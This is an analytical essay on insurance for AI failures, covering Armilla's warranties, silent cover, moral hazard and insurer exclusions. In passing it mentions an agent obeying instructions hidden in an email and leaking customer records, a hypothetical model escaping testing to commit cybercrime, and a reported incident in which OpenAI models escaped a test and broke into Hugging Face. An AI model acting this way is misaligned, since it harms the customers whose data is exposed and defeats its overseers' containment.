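Testing can help, up to a point. Say Armilla tests a coding tool on 1,000 charts and it gets 96% right, while the promised accuracy is 95%. Because 1,000 charts are only a sample, there is roughly a one in twenty chance that the tool's true accuracy is below 95%. A test on 10,000 charts would remove nearly all of that doubt. But no test on old charts can show how the tool will perform after the hospital changes its record system next spring. Armilla has completed more than 500 evaluations but hasn't published how many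 of the models it evaluated later failed.

The liability policy is harder to price because the insurer has to estimate how likely the model is to underperform, how likely someone is to sue if it does, and how much the case will cost. Testing helps mainly with the first estimate. For the other two, Armilla collects data on lawsuits, incidents and regulation in what it calls its AI Risk Hub. Armilla can also reject customers, and Tom Graham of Chaucer told the Financial Times that his company would refuse systems it thought too likely to break down.

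In 2023 Armilla said an assessment took a few hours, and its *AI Insurance* (2026) says cover can be in place within 24 hours. That is enough time to run automated tests and read a customer's documents, but not much time to learn how the customer's staff use the system.

### Silent AI cover and the gap in older policies

Many companies already have insurance that might pay for an AI failure. A policy provides silent AI cover if it neither expressly includes nor excludes AI losses, which leaves payment open to dispute. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* applies the term to cyber and technology policies that cover AI risks without mentioning them. Armilla instead offers affirmative cover, which expressly includes AI failure. When Armilla launched its policy, it quoted Ramakrishnan's warning that silent cover could repeat the "early, costly lessons of cyber risk".

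Armilla's case is that each of the usual policies was designed for a different kind of accident:

- Cyber insurance mainly deals with break-ins and attacks. A chatbot that invents a refund rule hasn't been hacked.
- Technology errors and omissions insurance, or tech E&O, covers claims that a technology product or service failed. It comes closest, but Armilla says the limits are often too low and that many companies using AI don't have it.
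- General liability insurance covers injury and property damage, while many AI mistakes only cost people money.

Tech E&O policies also usually exclude liability that a company has only because it agreed to it in a contract. An insurer may pay if a vendor carelessly sells a broken product. But if a careful vendor promised 95% accuracy and delivered 93%, it owes the customer money only because of the promise, so the exclusion probably applies. This is the strongest part of Armilla's argument, and it supports the warranty at least as much as the liability policy.

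Preet Gill of Lockton, a broker that offers Armilla's products to its clients, told the Financial Times that a policy covering up to $5 million might allow only $25,000 for AI losses. Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* finds that a single kind of AI loss could be covered by tech E&O, general liability or no policy at all, often depending on wording older than the technology. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a September report by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM that sets out four kinds of AI loss, from deepfake fraud to an outage at an AI provider, without matching any of them to a policy.

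But an insurer may still pay under a policy that doesn't mention AI. Levine, Pappas and Zullo (2025) discuss a bodily injury lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, which they see as much like any other defective-product case. They note that general liability policies typically pay to defend and settle injury claims. Courts also tend to read unclear policy wording in the customer's favour. A company with an old policy that never mentions AI may therefore be better off than one whose new policy excludes it. Armilla concedes that most of the AI exclusions insurers are considering are not yet in force.

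Buying a separate AI policy creates a new source of dispute between insurers. If an attacker hides instructions in an email and an AI agent follows them and sends out customer records, the cyber insurer and the AI insurer could each say that the other should pay. In February, Chaucer and Armilla (2026) launched Vanguard AI, a package meant to prevent such disputes. Chaucer's part covers security breaches and technology failures, and Armilla's covers harm from an AI system's behaviour where no cyber event has occurred. The companies divide mixed claims according to the harm, using rules agreed in advance. They described these rules in their announcement but didn't publish them.

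Armilla's *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* advises companies to ask whether their policy defines how to determine if a loss was "caused by AI" or leaves the insurer to decide when a claim arrives. Armilla's own customers have reason to ask a similar question about "underperformance", since in 2025 the insurer judged whether the AI had fallen below expectations.

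## Whether insuring AI failures makes AI safer

The argument that insurance makes AI safer has four steps. A company that pays for failures has a reason to measure how likely they are. It uses the results to set prices and conditions. Developers then improve their systems to get cheaper cover, or to get any cover at all, and the improved systems do less harm.

Adamson doesn't seem to have made this argument in public. He called for testing and disclosure in 2021, before Armilla sold insurance, and didn't mention prices. Ramakrishnan connected measurement with pricing, and Tom Graham of Chaucer said his company would turn away the riskiest systems. The full argument comes more from a rival, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) in San Francisco. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, two AIUC founders and a consultant (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) compare AI insurance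 to the fire insurance of Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia, which "rewarded safer building practices".

Armilla more often makes a weaker claim, that cover helps businesses adopt AI. One of its web pages is titled *Guarantee performance, accelerate sales*. The claim is plausible, but faster adoption can increase harm even while each system improves. If a vendor cuts its product's error rate from 6% to 4% and twice as many hospitals then use it, the product makes a third more errors in total. Whether patients are worse off depends on how many mistakes hospital staff made before they used the product.

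### Lessons from cyber insurance

The US government once hoped that insurers would improve computer security by learning from claims which safeguards worked, then charging less to companies that used them. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to make the cyber insurance market grow. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), two American academics who study insurance and cybersecurity, argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that cyber insurance did little for security.

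Insurers mostly relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if some of its old accounts lacked it. Because insurers learned so little from the answers, most set premiums by revenue and industry, and a company that spent more on security paid about the same as before.

Better checks existed, but insurers worried that customers would leave for a competitor that asked less of them. In a second article, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same pressure in AI insurance, where systems are harder to assess and experts agree less about which safeguards work. They also note that a jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised cyber insurers. Many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

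Armilla avoids part of this problem because it tests models. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may be able to predict failures in narrow uses where companies have used AI for some time, giving performance guarantees as an example. Software that codes hospital charts fits that description. But Schwarcz and Wolff add that such guarantees don't address the safety risks that people hope insurance will reduce. Armilla's liability policy covers more of those risks, including mistakes by chatbots and AI agents, but they are harder to measure, especially if cover has to start within 24 hours.

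Trout, who by January 2026 was a research fellow at AIUC, replies to the two academics in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). Trout points out that cyber insurers have started to scan customers' systems continuously and now agree on requiring certain controls. Testers can also attack an AI system cheaply to see how it fails, which nobody could do with a nuclear plant. Trout even defends crude pricing, because premiums that rise with the use of AI discourage excessive use. They do, but a hospital with a careful chatbot would still pay as much as one with a careless chatbot.

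Even a price that depends on safety may reward it only slightly. On a $200,000 subscription, the lowest rate in Armilla's 2024 warranty terms would save $4,000 a year compared with the highest. That doesn't pay for much engineering, but the $400,000 saved across 100 such customers might. An insurer's refusal to cover the product at all could have more effect, provided buyers insisted on insurance.

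Liability insurers can also reduce their losses without making anyone safer. After a cyberattack, the insurer sometimes supplies lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because victims might use the findings in court. The customer then learns less about preventing the next attack. Trout and the two academics agree that this happens, and all three want more mandatory disclosure. In Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), Wolff expects that better disclosure could widen the range of AI risks that insurers can price and manage.

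### Moral hazard and the size of the loss

Insurance can make AI less safe through moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that the benefits should outweigh this only if the insurer's pressure for care is stronger than the carelessness its cover encourages. That can happen only if companies were taking too little care to begin with.

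Companies often take too little care because they can't lose more than they own. A start-up with $5 million in assets might have a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million in damage. The expected damage would be $5 million a year, but the start-up's own expected loss would be 1% of $5 million, or $50,000. Spending $1 million to halve the risk would prevent $2.5 million in expected damage but save the start-up only $25,000. An insurer covering all the damage would have to charge at least $5 million a year, and could take $2.5 million off the premium if the start-up halved the risk. No such start-up would buy this policy voluntarily, which is why Trout wants governments to require cover for catastrophic risks.

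Trout expects much less from insurance against small losses and against product failures, where the victim is the customer. Customers already punish a bad product by leaving. This weakens the safety case for Armilla's warranty, since a hospital whose coding software keeps missing its target can cancel the contract with or without a refund.

Products whose quality buyers can't judge are an exception, since an insurer with money at stake is more credible than the vendor. This is probably the best safety argument for the warranty. A credit union can't easily tell MKIII's default model from a worse one, but a competitor with a worse model should find the same warranty expensive or impossible to get.

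The warranty also creates fairly little moral hazard. The vendor may no longer pay for the refund, but it still loses the customer. Under the 2024 terms, the buyer could recover only the price, so it had a reason to watch for mistakes.

The liability policy covers harm to outsiders, where Trout sees more potential for insurance to improve safety, but it pays at most $25 million. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies above about $100 million. Similarly, in studies of pollution insurance, cover for rare disasters such as oil spills seems to have reduced harm, while cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made it worse and at best improved it slightly.

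Trout's job at AIUC is a reason to treat the research with caution, although the research was finished before the job began and AIUC didn't fund it. The conclusion also doesn't reflect well on AIUC, because its policies are well below $100 million.

### Which AI losses insurers will accept

An insurer can reward safety only in AI systems it has knowingly agreed to insure, because it can't offer a discount for reducing a risk it hasn't priced. Romanosky and Robinson of the research organisation RAND spent much of 2026 reading the policy forms that insurers file with US states, along with federal lawsuit records, incident databases and state laws. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that they sorted insurers into three groups. Some exclude AI losses, some, including Armilla, expressly cover them, and the largest group does neither. RAND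 inferred this last group by elimination, so its size is less certain than the existence of the exclusions.

RAND also compared lawsuits with reported incidents. In one database, 150 of 249 generative AI lawsuits (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models. In another, 599 of 713 public incidents (84%) concerned misinformation or deepfakes.

Neither figure fits Armilla's products well. An accuracy test can't reveal whether a developer trained its model on pirated books, and most deepfakes do what their makers intended. But these databases cover ordinary business failures poorly. For example, a hospital that quietly got a refund for bad coding software would probably not appear in either.

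*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 threats, from invented answers to hijacked AI agents, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Using public materials, three people coded each of the 1,430 combinations as covered, excluded, unclear or without a public position. They counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, so the result is an upper limit on the cover that a customer could rely on. Among the hardest risks to insure, the researchers consider only one truly new: so many businesses depend on a few foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build, that one fault could hurt many of them at once.

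The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, is more pessimistic about generative AI as a whole. In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) judged it by nine criteria that insurers have used since the 1980s to decide whether they can cover a risk. Generative AI failed three because the largest possible loss is too big, the average loss is large and hard to estimate, and customers know far more than insurers about how they use AI. It passed only one of the other six without difficulty, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS.

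To show how widely losses vary, CSIS lists the C$812 that Air Canada paid over its chatbot and the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright case. It attributes both to AI producing false content, but Anthropic's case was about pirated books. An insurer that covered only chatbot mistakes would face a narrower range of losses, which is an argument for limited products like Armilla's.

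### One hundred policies and one model

An example shows why shared models worry insurers. An insurer sells 100 policies of $1 million each, and each customer has a 2% chance per year of a failure that costs the full amount. The average loss is 100 × 0.02 × $1 million = $2 million a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of more than five in a year is about 1.5%, and the chance of more than ten is below 1 in 100,000, so $10 million would almost always cover a year's losses.

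If all 100 customers use the same model and fail only when it fails, again with a 2% chance per year, the average loss is still $2 million. But the insurer pays nothing in 49 years out of 50, on average, and $100 million in the other, when its $10 million would cover a tenth of the claims. It would have an 82% chance of getting through its first ten years without a claim, and might conclude that the business was safe and sell more of it.

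Real customers fall somewhere in between because they use the same model differently. One has staff check every answer, while another lets the model make payments.

Correlated loss also weakens the incentive for safety. An insurer can give a hospital a discount for having nurses check a chatbot's advice, but only the developer can repair the underlying model, and it pays little when a customer suffers a loss. CSIS notes that OpenAI's standard terms cap what it owes a business customer at the fees for the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. A customer that paid $50,000 in that period and lost $1 million could normally recover $50,000 at most.

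### When insurers exclude AI

While Armilla and a few others add AI cover, many larger insurers are preparing to remove it. The think tank CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators approved over 80% of such requests. W.R. Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover merely because the person suing it mentioned AI. CSIS describes these exclusions as regulating by withdrawal. Unlike a fire insurer that tells a building owner to install sprinklers, an insurer that excludes AI doesn't tell a business what would make its AI insurable.

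Exclusions might still reduce harm, though crudely. A shop that can't insure its chatbot has to pay for the mistakes itself, so it may watch the chatbot more closely or switch it off. CSIS worries more about businesses switching AI off, because it wants American companies to adopt AI quickly.

It may also overstate how far insurers have retreated. AIG obtained permission for an exclusion but says it has no current plans to use it, and RAND has no figures on how many insurers have adopted the industry's standard AI exclusions. The insurance law scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already cover AI liability and because cyber insurance also started small. However, Kenneally (2026) finds in *Artificial Insurance* that even the most relevant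 cyber and technology policies leave companies exposed to significant AI harms.

CSIS proposes four remedies:

- A national database of AI incidents, with confidential voluntary reports and, if Congress agrees, compulsory reports of severe ones.
- A working group of state and federal officials to recommend narrower exclusions and a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI.
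- A federal backstop for catastrophes, which would pay only after private cover and an industry-funded pool had run out.
- Licensed independent organisations that would verify AI systems against measurable standards.

The database has the widest support. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurance will make AI safer, also want compulsory incident reporting. The verification proposal is more disputed. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed it, paid for the CSIS report. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that AI developers would shop around for a lenient verifier, as issuers of securities did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS answers that governments would license the verifiers and that an insurer relying on one would still be risking its own money. The second answer is stronger, because a licensed verifier would still want repeat business.

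### Rival insurers and catastrophic harm

Munich Re, which was selling performance cover before Armilla existed, insures a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. AIUC insures only customers that meet its own standard, AIUC-1, with outside evaluations every quarter. This comes closest to the argument that insurance makes AI safer, because customers have to keep meeting the standard. AIUC's policies go up to $50 million, twice Armilla's limit.

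Cowbell, a cyber insurer, faces the risk that criminals will use AI to attack its customers. Testing a customer's chatbot would do little to reduce this risk. Simon Hughes, Cowbell's chief commercial officer, said that Anthropic's Mythos model could find software flaws on a scale "beyond what anyone is capable of defending against".

None of these limits comes close to the cost of a catastrophe. Trout puts the damage from NotPetya, a cyberattack in 2017, at roughly $10 billion, or 400 times Armilla's highest limit. Trout proposes requiring a few leading developers to carry cover of $2 billion or more, preferably through a mutual, an insurer that they would own together. Because they would share the losses, each would have a reason to watch the others. Trout expects the ordinary market to fail for cover much above $500 million. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which AIUC helped to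 write, argues that limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if the industry coordinates.

Trout's 2025 paper gave a hypothetical example of an accident that might justify such cover, in which a model escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The harm was limited. Insuring the businesses that use OpenAI's products would have done nothing to prevent the break-in. An insurer would have had to put pressure on OpenAI itself, which reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks.

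Trout's evidence that insurers can prevent accidents comes from other industries. American workplace injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after employers became liable for injuries and their insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers. Serious incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than 90%. Insurers contributed to these declines, but so did government regulators and better machinery.

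A study of American car insurance is an example of more direct evidence. Trout reports that drivers who let their insurer monitor them were already safer than average, and became 30% safer still under monitoring. Simply comparing them with other drivers would have overstated the effect of monitoring. Armilla could similarly compare the same models' error rates before and after it insured them, but it hasn't published such figures.
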